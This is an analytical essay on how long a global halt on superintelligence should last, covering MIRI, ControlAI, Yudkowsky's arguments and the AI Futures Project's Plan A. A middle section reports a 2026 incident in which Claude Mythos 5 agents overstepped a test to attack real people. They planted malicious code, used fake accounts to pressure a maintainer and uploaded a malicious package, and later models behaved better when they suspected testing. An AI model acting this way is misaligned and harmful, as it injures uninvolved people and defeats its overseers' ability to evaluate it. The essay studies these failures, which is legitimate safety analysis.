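ControlAI has since campaigned for a simple prohibition. In *The Direct Institutional Plan*, it proposes to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then inform every relevant person in the democratic process. Its campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, asks visitors to support a ban. Miotti returned to the Future of Life Institute's podcast in February 2026 for an episode titled *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*.

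In the June article *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) called for an international prohibition but gave no number of years. He argued that a ban is necessary because "there is no technical solution in sight" that would keep people in control. That reason would no longer apply if someone found a solution, so his proposal now looks more like MIRI's indefinite halt than a permanent ban. Dropping the number makes the demand simpler, and politicians can support a ban without having to defend choosing twenty years rather than ten or fifty.

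But the question that ControlAI faced over the twenty-year figure is still unanswered. In the same article, Miotti warned that better algorithms and chips might, within a few years, make superintelligence possible with so little equipment that nobody could monitor the work. He used this to argue for acting quickly, but it also means that a ban starting now would have to slow those improvements, or cope with them, to work for twenty years. The enforcement he described in the article relies mainly on the size of today's data centres and the small number of companies that make advanced chips.

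ControlAI has had its clearest political success in Britain. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, a 2026 article that mentions ControlAI, the Labour peer and former minister Lord Hunt supported a prohibition "for the foreseeable future". He described a call from late 2025 for work on superintelligence to stop until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that it can be done safely. By June, according to Miotti, more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada had warned of the extinction risk and called for binding limits, up to a ban.

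In September, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that bills in the United States and Britain would ban the technology. The MP Alex Sobel proposed the British bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Eight days later, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

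## Why might alignment take decades of research?

ControlAI wants twenty years mainly to build institutions. The argument that the research itself could take decades comes from Yudkowsky, who made it most fully in his June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, which MIRI now publishes in a revised version. The essay lists many reasons to expect the first superintelligence to kill everyone, some of which bear on how long the research would take. Yudkowsky argues that developers cannot read or choose the goals of the systems they train, and that the worst faults will appear only in systems so capable that nobody would survive the mistake. On his account, developers therefore can't find those faults by trial and error, and must get the first dangerous system right with what they already know.

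Yudkowsky wants the time to meet a standard well below perfection. He would accept a system that carried out some superhuman feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks present methods fall far short of that standard.

### Goals that nobody can read or set

Developers train a model to score well on some measure, and Yudkowsky argues that it can do so without adopting that measure as its goal. His example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured our ancestors only for leaving descendants, but it produced people who want sex. While people lived as their ancestors had, that desire led to children reliably enough. Once they invented contraception, they could satisfy it without having children. A model trained to be helpful could likewise end up with aims that lead to helpful behaviour in training but to something else when it has options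 it never had there.

The measure is also unreliable. When people rate a model's answers, a bad answer that fools the raters can earn the same reward in training as a good one.

Developers could correct a wrong goal if they could see it. Scher and colleagues write that researchers can sometimes find features in a model's weights that correspond to particular inputs or outputs, but that nobody can adjust the weights by hand to give the model a chosen goal. They also write that companies have failed to solve easier problems, such as jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Yudkowsky adds that a partial view inside the model could mislead developers. If they train a model against a detector of hostile thoughts, they will get fewer hostile thoughts overall, but more of the kind the detector misses.

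Critics dispute the comparison with evolution. Natural selection could act only on genes, which hold far less information than a brain and none of what a person learns in life. Training acts on every weight directly, so some critics think it is more like an upbringing, and people usually absorb the values of the culture they grow up in. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, adds that no engineer supervised evolution, ready to pause it and try clever test cases. These are good reasons to think that training can shape goals better than evolution did, but they don't give developers a way to check that it has.

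### One critical attempt

Engineers made steam engines safer by learning from failures. Yudkowsky's central claim is that this will not work for alignment because of the "first critical try", his term for the first time anyone runs a system that could kill everyone if it were misaligned. The system need not be a full superintelligence. One of his examples is a system that can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself.

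Yudkowsky argues that experiments on weaker systems would not be enough. Alignment training has to happen where mistakes are survivable, but its effects must hold in situations where mistakes would be fatal. Some faults, such as deliberate deception, may not exist until a system reaches a certain level of ability. Without other evidence, Yudkowsky suggests guessing that deception appears about halfway through the sequence of alignment problems that emerge as AI grows more capable. About half of the problems would then appear only after systems had begun to deceive the people testing them. A real opportunity to overpower humanity might come last, and researchers can only imitate it in a laboratory.

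The halfway figure is a guess made in ignorance, as Yudkowsky himself says. But the argument requires only that some serious problems appear late, when good test results have become hard to trust.

Kraus objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain why there should be a sharp divide between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first AIs that could end the world. If abilities grow smoothly, developers could use each generation to make the next one safer. Other critics compare future AI to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend a long time in that middle range, occasionally trying and failing to resist control, while developers observe and correct them.

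MIRI's researchers doubt that the middle range will last long. They point out that in the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having beaten the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. But Go is a narrow case, and language models have spent years well above most people at some tasks and below them at others.

A better reply to the step-by-step approach does not depend on how fast AI improves. Even if progress is gradual, AI's chance of winning a conflict with humanity must at some point rise from negligible to good. A patient system with the wrong goal would behave well until then, so its behaviour could change abruptly even if its abilities grew smoothly. The step-by-step approach would succeed if misaligned systems were impatient or clumsy and revealed their goals early. Some evidence on whether they do this has emerged since this summer.

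### The incident of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tests how well frontier models can carry out cyberattacks. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during one of these tests. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had given AI agents a hacking challenge, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Nine of those runs were among the 43 that used Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

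In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project unrelated to the test. It submitted the code, created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants into helping. The attempt did no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

Mythos 5's written reasoning called its targets "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it honestly mistook real people for part of the exercise, that would be much less worrying than a willingness to hurt people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by replaying the run with simulated tools. The researchers took the model's summary of its work from just before the attack and added as many as sixteen pieces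 of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four additions, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all sixteen, it attacked every time. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. A developer who tested the model only by asking it about right and wrong would have gotten good answers and could have missed worse behavior on those tasks.

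Anthropic had already investigated four similar incidents in its own testing. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software, and fifteen systems installed it. Anthropic first announced that the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation because it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. Its researchers then read the transcripts closely, replayed them with altered evidence and examined the model's internal activity. They concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning had been biased toward continuing, but they found no single cause in its training. The audits before release had given no warning. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the PyPI attack because the reasoning was persuasive.

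All this supports the claim that developers cannot reliably read or set a model's goals. The company that built Mythos 5 had the model's weights, its full reasoning and months to investigate, but still could not say with confidence what the model had believed.

The incidents give less support to the claim that serious problems stay hidden until it is too late. These problems came to light in models too weak to do irreversible harm, and newer models have since behaved better, which looks much like ordinary trial and error. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In UK AISI's replays, the newer Opus 5.5 never attacked. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the biased reasoning, which may explain part of the improvement.

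Two other results suggest the same thing. In an analysis by UK AISI, every model sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests, but more capable models did not clearly cheat more, which suggests that the choice of training methods matters a lot. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) looked for sabotage of safety research by four frontier models and confirmed no cases.

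It is hard to know how much of the improvement is real. Järviniemi and colleagues think Opus 5.5 may have held back partly because it more often suspected it was in an alignment test. Models that suspect this generally don't attack. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised simulations too often to trust the results. The other six models, including Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, frequently attacked in situations where they would say, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

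As models get better at recognising tests, good behaviour in a test becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. This can happen even if a model has no secret plan, because it only has to be more careful when it thinks someone is watching. Yudkowsky predicted this difficulty in 2022.

But Anthropic also found that its models never tried to hide what they had done and never pursued a goal beyond the assigned task. They were reckless rather than scheming for power. The incidents therefore show that developers' checks miss dangerous behaviour, but they don't show whether a more capable system would want to take over.

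### A textbook from the future

Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible. In *AGI Ruin* he imagines that we obtain a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that turned out to work. With it, he thinks, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Almost all of the century would have gone into discovering those ideas. On this view, the world lacks accumulated knowledge, which more chips or money can't directly replace.

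His illustration comes from the history of neural networks. Each unit in a network passes its input through a simple mathematical function. For decades most researchers used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. Training works by sending corrections backwards through the network, and the flat parts of the curve weaken them at every layer, so networks with many layers learned badly. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is much simpler. It leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

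ReLU(*x*) = max(*x*, 0)

ReLUs let corrections pass through many more layers of a neural network than sigmoids do. A student can learn the ReLU formula in a minute, yet the field took decades to adopt it. Yudkowsky fears that people will build the first superintelligence with the alignment equivalent of sigmoids.

Kunihiko Fukushima used the rectified linear unit (ReLU) in a neural network in 1969, about forty years before it became standard. Researchers lacked evidence that it was the right function until they trained large networks with it and with the function it replaced, then compared the results. In alignment, the decisive comparison would require a system dangerous enough to kill everyone. Researchers might therefore develop many promising ideas during a long halt and still not know which ones work.

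Yudkowsky treats the deadline and the single attempt as separate difficulties, and writes that either alone would be a terrible challenge by historical standards. A halt removes only the deadline. When he says that ordinary human science could solve alignment in a hundred years, he imagines that researchers also get unlimited retries, which a halt can't give them. His scenario therefore explains why extra time should help, but it isn't evidence that a century would be enough, or that alignment would take anywhere near that long. MIRI doubts that ordinary researchers could succeed in a single attempt even with plenty of time, which is one reason it wants to make people more intelligent.

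### Why more researchers might not be enough

If the safety work would take thirty years at the present pace, governments could try to finish it sooner by hiring many more people. This works when different teams can solve parts of a problem separately, but it works badly when each insight depends on the one before. Alignment researchers use the term *serial time* for the years that such a chain of discoveries takes, however many people work on it.

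The science of heat, which Miotti compares to the study of intelligence, shows how each discovery can depend on earlier ones. Daniel Fahrenheit made reliable mercury thermometers in 1714. Around 1760, Joseph Black used thermometers to show that melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer, which meant that heat and temperature were different things. In the 1840s James Joule measured how much mechanical work produces a given amount of heat, and in 1850 Rudolf Clausius used that result when he stated the laws of thermodynamics. A thousand extra physicists in 1714 could not have started on Clausius's problem, because nobody could have stated it yet.

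Still, those 136 years are a poor guide to how much of the delay was unavoidable. Few people studied heat, most of them had other work, and Sadi Carnot's important book of 1824 went almost unread for a decade. A bigger, better-connected field would have gone faster. Concentrated effort can also produce results very quickly once the main theory exists. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945. Much of the disagreement over how long a halt should last is about whether alignment is closer to heat in 1714 or to fission in 1939.

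Yudkowsky has another reason to doubt that more researchers would help. He wrote in 2022 that the field could not tell real progress from apparent progress, so a billion dollars would produce mostly noise. If he is right, extra researchers would add proposals faster than anyone could evaluate them. People who study current models can point to measurable progress, such as the fall from 80% to 30% in Anthropic's reconstruction. Yudkowsky's objection would then be that nobody knows whether such progress will carry over to a superintelligence.

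Research also needs more than time. A reader of MIRI's draft agreement objected that researchers benefit from computing power for experiments, talent, money, and more capable models that they can study or use as assistants. A halt would give them more years, but MIRI's limits on training would keep them from getting new, more capable models. Thirty years of research under a halt might therefore achieve less than thirty years with better access to such models. Another reader replied that the international body running the halt could grant safety researchers extra computing power when they showed they needed it. The biggest uncertainty in the argument from serial time is whether more capable AI could do much of the research itself and so shorten the chain of serial steps.

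### A worked example

No one has a reliable estimate of how long alignment will take, but invented numbers can show how this uncertainty affects the choice of how long to halt. Suppose alignment is equally likely to need less than 3 years of research, 3 to 15 years, 15 to 50 years, or more than 50 years, so each has a 25% chance. A halt is long enough if the research finishes before the halt ends.

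| Length of halt | Chance that it is long enough (invented numbers) |
|---|---|
| 5 years | At least 25% |
| 20 years | At least 50% |
| 50 years | 75% |

The figures for 5 and 20 years are minimums because each halt also covers part of the next range. If the chances are spread evenly within each range, the figures rise to about 29% and 54%.

A 15-year halt would give even odds of success, but few people would accept even odds on human extinction. To raise the chance of success from 50% to 75%, governments would have to extend the halt to 50 years. Each of the first three years adds about 8 percentage points, but each year between the fifteenth and the fiftieth adds only about 0.7. A government that wanted a 90% chance would need to know how long alignment would take in the slowest quarter of cases. The halt might have to last 60 years or 300, and the invented numbers are not detailed enough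 to determine which.

The slow cases, or the tail of the distribution, determine how long a cautious halt must be. Good news about the easy cases does not shorten it. If researchers learned that everything they had expected to take up to 15 years would take only one, a government that wanted a 75% chance of success would still need a halt that could last 50 years.

Governments could prepare for a 50-year halt without promising to wait that long, and end it early if the research was finished sooner. Again assuming an even spread within each range, the halt would then last about 23 years on average, with the same 75% chance of success as a fixed 50-year halt. In half of the cases, alignment would be finished within 15 years, and a fixed halt would keep everyone waiting for at least another 35.

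The time saved depends on people being able to tell when alignment is finished. If they can't, they may mistake a failure for success and end the halt too early, which a long fixed term would at least prevent. The example also ignores work that reduces the danger without removing it. Someone who thinks alignment has a 95% chance of success within three years will find little reason here for decades of preparation, unless they consider the remaining 5% too great a risk.

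### "Need" and "might need"

Scher and colleagues do not always distinguish between a halt that must last decades and one that might need to. They list "halting for decades" as a necessary part of their plan, but their argument about the halt's length supports only preparing for a long one.

The reader who raised the point about computing power and talent noticed this too, and agreed that the world might need to halt for decades but rejected the claim that it must. The criticism is fair. Scher and colleagues say they are not trying to prove how hard alignment is, and they cite Yudkowsky's essay for the claim that the hardest problems will come late. That essay gives reasons to expect difficulty but does not estimate how many discoveries are missing or how long each would take.

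Some critics think the underlying theory cannot support an estimate of decades because no observation could refute the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behaviour by models as evidence of strange goals, but they can explain good behaviour by saying that the models are too weak to gain from behaving otherwise. These critics prefer to rely on the record of actual models, which became far easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as developers found and fixed problems.

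Parts of the theory can be tested. A method that let developers choose a model's goal, and confirm the result by inspecting the model's internals, would refute the claim that nobody can do so. Yudkowsky also warns that problems developers have suppressed may return in more capable models, and researchers can watch for that. But the critics are right that the most important claim can't be tested in advance, because no test on a weak system can settle how a system will act when it first has a real chance of taking power. It is therefore unreasonable to be sure that decades are necessary, but nobody can use today's well-behaved models to show that a few years would be enough.

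In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president and was then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought that even decades of hard work might or might not be enough to prepare for advanced AI. In his view, preparing would take alignment breakthroughs that nobody could put a date on, as well as much better security against the theft of models. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at somewhere between 10% and 90% if developers built advanced AI soon and in roughly the way they were going.

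If it had been up to Karnofsky, the world would have paused AI development at once, resumed when people could see how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and then paused again. He thought this cycle could plausibly last for decades or more. So someone who agrees with Kraus that AI can improve gradually and safely may still have reason to prepare for a very long process, though researchers could study more capable systems along the way.

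## Could more capable AI do the research sooner?

Many people who share MIRI's fears oppose a decades-long halt because it would hold back the AI systems that might help most with alignment. Some argue that researchers need advanced models to experiment on. Others argue that AI could soon do the research itself and complete decades of human work in a few years.

### Models to experiment on

Six months after the Future of Life Institute's letter, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), by the machine-learning researcher Nora Belrose, made the case for experiments. Engineers almost never get a complicated system right the first time, so they watch what it does, correct it, and watch again. Belrose argued that a pause would interrupt this process by leaving researchers with nothing stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align pretty well.

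As evidence, Belrose pointed to the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general system to study. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran small experiments on toy problems. Belrose calls this period the last "pause" and thinks it went badly. According to Belrose, MIRI has admitted that its efforts "utterly failed", though MIRI's own phrase was "largely failed". The real advances, in Belrose's view, came from people working on language models, who used human ratings to turn hard-to-control text generators into assistants that mostly follow instructions. Belrose expects that in another pause, plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them.

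AI development was not paused before 2020, though. Few people worked in the field then, so its slow progress may have been due as much to a lack of researchers as to a lack of models. A halt that began now would also leave researchers with models far more capable than GPT-4, and MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using them. One critic of halts compared aligning AGI today to making jetliners safe while everyone still flies turboprops, and someone else replied that nobody had made the turboprops safe yet. Anthropic's trouble in explaining Mythos 5's attacks suggests that researchers still have plenty to learn from current models.

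Belrose's argument is more persuasive about problems that only stronger models have. GPT-4 could not carry out a long hacking task on its own, so another ten years of studying it would not have uncovered the recklessness that appeared in Mythos 5. Whatever capability level development is halted at, some problems will appear only above it. Yudkowsky agrees that the worst problems come late and concludes that developers should stay below the level where they appear until they have a theory. Belrose thinks developers would encounter the problems gradually and could use well-tested AIs from each generation to help align the next. On this view, almost all catastrophic risk comes from sudden jumps in capability.

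Belrose also thinks a pause would make such a jump more likely. Most pause proposals in 2023 did not restrict chip research, and the computing power that a dollar buys had been doubling every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. If the pause then ended all at once, developers could use the whole improvement immediately. The objection is weaker against MIRI's draft treaty, which restricts research on better AI chips and puts chip factories under inspection, though these measures make the halt harder to enforce.

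Governments could also give researchers better test subjects without giving up on halting. If researchers ran out of things to learn from existing models, regulators could permit slightly more capable ones and then halt development again, much as Karnofsky suggested in 2023.

### AI as the researcher

*Automated alignment research* means using AI systems to do the research needed to align more capable ones. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes an extreme version, in which AIs do virtually all the work of developing aligned successors and also make the strategic decisions. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines putting "tens of billions of researcher-years" into alignment.

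A number like that is a poor guide to how soon the work would finish, because extra researchers can't shorten a chain of discoveries in which each one depends on the last. But an AI that reads, calculates and writes many times faster than a person would shorten every step that consists of thinking. It would save less time on steps that consist of waiting for an experiment, since the chips limit how fast a training run can go.

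OpenAI adopted a plan of this kind in 2022. Rob Bensinger, writing for his MIRI colleagues Yudkowsky and Soares, praised the company for publishing a plan at all. But Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the approach, which Bensinger described as a variant of "use relatively unaligned AI to align AI".

Supporters of a long halt think an AI able to solve alignment would already be dangerous. It would have to understand how training produces goals and how a system with the wrong goals might go unnoticed. An AI that knew this well enough to fix the problem would also know how to exploit it. A weaker AI would be safer but could only help with the easier parts. Having AI do the research would therefore work only if, at some level of ability, it could do the hard parts but was still too weak to defeat the people overseeing it.

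It is unclear whether an AI could be capable enough to do the hard part of alignment but too weak to take over the world. AI abilities are uneven, and a system can be brilliant at mathematics but bad at seizing power. The abilities needed for alignment are closer to the dangerous ones, because the research studies how AI systems think and deceive. Mythos 5 attacked real people while still far too weak to take over the world, so AI can certainly be untrustworthy but survivable. Nobody has shown that an AI at that level can do the hard part of alignment.

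The other objection is that people couldn't check the answer. Suppose an AI produces a method for aligning a superintelligence, with five hundred pages of argument. Human experts have to decide whether the method works before anyone tries it on a system that could kill everyone. Yudkowsky says experts already disagree about which human proposals are any good. If so, they may be no better at judging the AI's. A deceptive AI would easily mislead them, and an honest but mistaken one might be just as persuasive. Supporters of automated research recognise the difficulty. Redwood Research, for example, asks how to get good work from AIs on "extremely hard to check open ended tasks".

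### How much of alignment can people check?

How much research time AI could save depends partly on how easily people can recognise a right answer. This is easiest in mathematics. If a mathematician writes a proof in the formal language Lean, a program can check each step, so nobody has to trust the author or even follow the idea. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they wanted to prove. Even an AI that failed nine times in ten could transform a field like this, because weeding out the failures with the program would take little effort.

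In fields without such a program, AIs could produce proposals faster than people can read them. Other AIs could review the proposals, but language models tend to favour their own output. Reviewers biased towards AI-written work could approve a great deal of mediocre research, even without any scheming.

Some alignment research produces measurements, though not proofs. For example, in its reconstruction of the PyPI attack, Anthropic could count how often each model did severe harm. An AI could try thousands of changes to training and keep those that lowered that rate. AI will probably speed up this kind of work a lot, though a model that recognises the test can make the measurement unreliable.

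Alexander hopes that AI researchers could make alignment more like mathematics. At best, he thinks, they would replace today's systems with a more mathematical kind of AI, so that people could prove things about it, such as that it was aligned or at least accepted correction. A program could then check the proof. But somebody would first have to define "aligned" in formal language, and a proof checker can't detect whether the definition leaves out something people care about. This approach would still be progress, because experts can examine a short definition more thoroughly than a whole research programme.

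Other questions can't be settled by measurement or proof, such as whether a method that works on systems with no chance of taking over will still work on one that has a real chance. People would have to judge the answer by the arguments for it, and nobody has seen a finished solution to compare it with.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose alignment would take human researchers 30 years, and AI can do a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, while the rest goes at human speed. The time needed is then:

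years = 30 × ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI can speed up 80% of the work tenfold, the 30 years shrink to 8.4. A thousandfold speed-up brings the total down only to about 6, because the remaining 20% still takes 6 years. If AI can speed up just 40% of the work, even a thousandfold speed-up leaves about 18 years. Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors.

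Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large *p* is. Someone who thinks most of alignment is measurable should expect AI to shorten decades of research to years. MIRI thinks the field lacks judgement, in which case faster AI would mainly produce more proposals for people to judge.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, sets out Plan A, the most detailed proposal for using AI to do the research without racing to superintelligence. It was written by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, the race ends in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Plan A describes what they think should happen instead.

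The authors wrote Plan A as a year-by-year story because they think most policy proposals stop seeming workable when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. They recommend the plan without predicting that governments will adopt it, but they do predict what would follow if governments did. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that individual authors put the likelihood of Plan A happening at between 3% and 15%. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that probably won't listen.

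In the story, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the agreement, it would have arrived in 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's announcement. The authors needed a date for the story, but they want governments to act soon because they think companies could build smarter-than-human AI any time in the next one to ten years.

In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the slowdown begins with a halt. Each country declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world stops training new models while negotiations continue. Training then resumes under a rule called Total Research Transparency, which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, though not the weights. A government that objects to a foreign company's work can raise the matter and perhaps agree a ban with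 other governments. Publication also makes research less profitable, since competitors can copy any advance, but Dean, a co-author, conceded in a podcast that regulators would have to do most of the slowing.

In the story, the United States and China follow the halt by setting a ceiling on how capable any model may be, which they raise together. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing but speaks only for himself, describes this as going as fast as possible without compromising on safety. Around five years after the agreement, models reach the level of top human experts, and the two countries hold the ceiling there. Large numbers of these AIs then work on alignment. The authors don't assume that the AIs are trustworthy yet, so keeping them secure is very important. Governments allow superintelligence only when they have very high confidence in alignment, which takes another five years.

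Both governments also want to be able to undo this. China puts its new data centres in Canada and the United States puts its new ones in Mongolia, each within easy reach of the other's military. If the agreement broke down, China would destroy its computers in Canada before the Americans could seize them, and the United States would do the same to its own in Mongolia. The authors call this "mutually assured compute destruction".

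Plan A is slow only compared with the alternative its authors fear. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy in the Plan A scenario roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans are in paid work. MIRI's halt would leave the world much more like it is now.

### Why a decade?

The authors arrive at a decade mainly by considering how long an agreement would last. They cite the START nuclear arms treaties, which fell apart after about thirty years. If the agreement will end anyway, they would rather reach superintelligence under good conditions than resume the race in a crisis.

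Alexander adds the danger of secret projects. The plan assumes that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips and that a rival would use the remaining 1.5% to build the most dangerous AI it could. The AI Futures Project calculates that the rival would need somewhat more than ten years. Methods and chips would also keep improving until university laboratories could train a dangerous AI, and inspectors could not keep track of them all. Other risks, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, also add up while people wait.

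Plan A's decade comes from limits on the time available, much as ControlAI's twenty years came from the time institutions need, so neither is an estimate of how long alignment takes. The evidence for a limit as short as a decade is mixed. Alexander also cites the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years, but START held for about as long as Yudkowsky thought the safety work might take. Alexander says most of these reasons set a limit of decades.

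If the research goes badly, the authors would keep AI at the expert level past 2040, until they had the confidence they wanted. Alexander writes that people should give the AIs until 2100 if they need that long to be sure. One supporter says the plan would fall back on making humans more intelligent, which is also what MIRI wants to use a halt for.

In that case, Plan A could turn into a halt lasting decades. During the halt, thousands of companies would have expert-level AI, and the world would have far more computing power than it has now. All the authors' reasons for doubting that an agreement can last would still apply, and a breakdown would be more dangerous than one under MIRI's treaty. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, compares the extra computers to flammable material around a fire. In the scenario, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033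 and about ten thousandfold by 2040. If the agreement failed and the computers survived, AI could improve itself much faster than it could today.

### Plan A or a shutdown?

The AI Futures Project compares its proposal, Plan A, with several others, including a shutdown it calls Plan S. Its members take Plan S seriously, and one wrote in the discussion under the project's announcement that it "might even be better than Plan A". The version of Plan S they like best is shorter than MIRI's halt.

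| | Plan A | The AI Futures Project's preferred Plan S | MIRI's halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable models | Stop briefly, then resume under a shared ceiling | Stop for at least three to five years, then resume slowly | Stop until there is a scientific consensus on safety |
| Expert-level AI | After about five years | Later than in Plan A | Not during the halt |
| Superintelligence | After about ten years, if confidence in alignment is very high | Much later than in Plan A | Only after the halt |

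Lifland prefers Plan A because he doubts that any agreement would last. He puts the chance that it would dissolve or lose much of its effect within five years at roughly 35–40%, and stresses how uncertain this is. If an agreement lasted only three years, Plan A would at least have used better AIs to get some alignment research done, much more than a shutdown would have produced in that time. He also guesses that better AIs could help keep the agreement going, for example by improving inspection technology.

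The numbers support his argument less than he suggests. Friedman reports that Plan A's own analysis puts the risk of collapse or serious impairment at about 48% within ten years. Combined with Lifland's figure, this means that an agreement that survived its first five years would have at least an 80% chance of surviving the next five. Plan A would not have its best researchers, expert-level AIs, until around year five. Most of the danger to the agreement would therefore come while Plan A's advantage over a shutdown was still small.

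Lifland says that if the shutdown were very unlikely to break down, he would consider the two plans close in value and might prefer the shutdown. He would still want to build superintelligence eventually, probably within 30 to 100 years.

Supporters of a shutdown doubt that governments could run Plan A. One commenter pointed out that Plan S needs only a simple rule that nobody trains a new AI until there is a very strong consensus that it's a good idea. Plan A needs regulators to keep deciding which models are safe enough, under constant pressure to approve the next one. The commenter thinks Plan A makes sense only if governments prove surprisingly competent. Lifland agrees that a shutdown is harder to get wrong at the start and that Plan A carries a higher risk that someone raises the ceiling too fast.

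Another commenter under the announcement imagined how regulating AI methods might go. An Indian company publishes a paper about making its model more pleasant to use, and some academics notice that the model also seems slightly smarter. American officials are busy with complaints about biased models and a floating data centre that is harming fish. By the time they raise the matter with India, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. A month later, signs emerge that models trained this way may be more inclined to scheme, and heads of government have to decide whether the evidence justifies a serious confrontation. The commenter thinks such regulation could slow the progress of methods by a factor of two at most, and would prefer to control chips because they are physical objects.

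The same commenter proposed destroying many existing chips and the factories that make them. If the agreement then failed, countries would need perhaps ten to twenty years to rebuild before they could train frontier models again, and they could use that time to revive the agreement. This would remove much of Lifland's reason for hurrying. One of Plan A's authors thought the idea was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried about secret projects. In a world without data centres, a hidden stock of 100,000 chips might give a country a decisive advantage rather than the small one it would give in a world full of them.

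People also disagree about whether Plan A's AIs would be useful enough to justify the danger. One critic argued that AIs are not on track to become good at the tasks that limit progress in alignment research, and doubted that dozens of companies would apply the best safety methods correctly every time for years. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the AI Futures Project's own advice, which is to prefer Plan S if the agreement looks stable and more capable AIs would add little to safety or too much risk, and Plan A if the agreement looks fragile and those AIs would be both helpful and safe.

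Some supporters of a shutdown think that they and supporters of Plan A exaggerate their differences. Both plans begin with countries finding the chips, putting them under inspection and stopping new training. One shutdown supporter argued that a government that had done all of Plan A would need only two or three more steps to reach a shutdown, so it makes little sense to call Plan A realistic and a shutdown impossible. A supporter of Plan A replied that a shutdown is probably a bit harder politically, but that even this isn't obvious, since voters who dislike AI might prefer a shutdown to a plan that automates much of the economy.

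The reply about extra steps is convincing when it comes to starting a shutdown. Continuing one could be harder than continuing Plan A, because Plan A would give governments and companies new benefits every year for staying in the agreement, while a shutdown would require them to keep giving those benefits up. But Plan A's benefits would come from increasingly powerful AI, which would also make cheating more tempting.

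The supporter of Plan A observed that if the body running MIRI's halt began to approve new training, the world would be more or less back in Plan A. The two sides dispute whether MIRI has a proper exit plan, and they want different evidence before anyone trains a more capable model. Supporters of Plan A would accept good evidence that people could keep an untrustworthy AI under control. MIRI wants justified confidence that the work can go ahead without catastrophe, and doubts that experiments on weaker systems can provide it.

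Someone who wants a halt lasting decades might still want to prepare AIs to do alignment research in case governments refuse to halt. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, treats Plan A and a shutdown as versions of the same aim, a global pause "hopefully lasting decades". If that fails, he wants the AI companies that take alignment seriously to stop together just short of superintelligence. They would use their lead over less careful rivals, which might be two months or six, to do alignment research with the most advanced AIs available. He calls this plan dangerous but doesn't know a better one if the race continues.

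## Why wait for more intelligent humans, and how long would that take?

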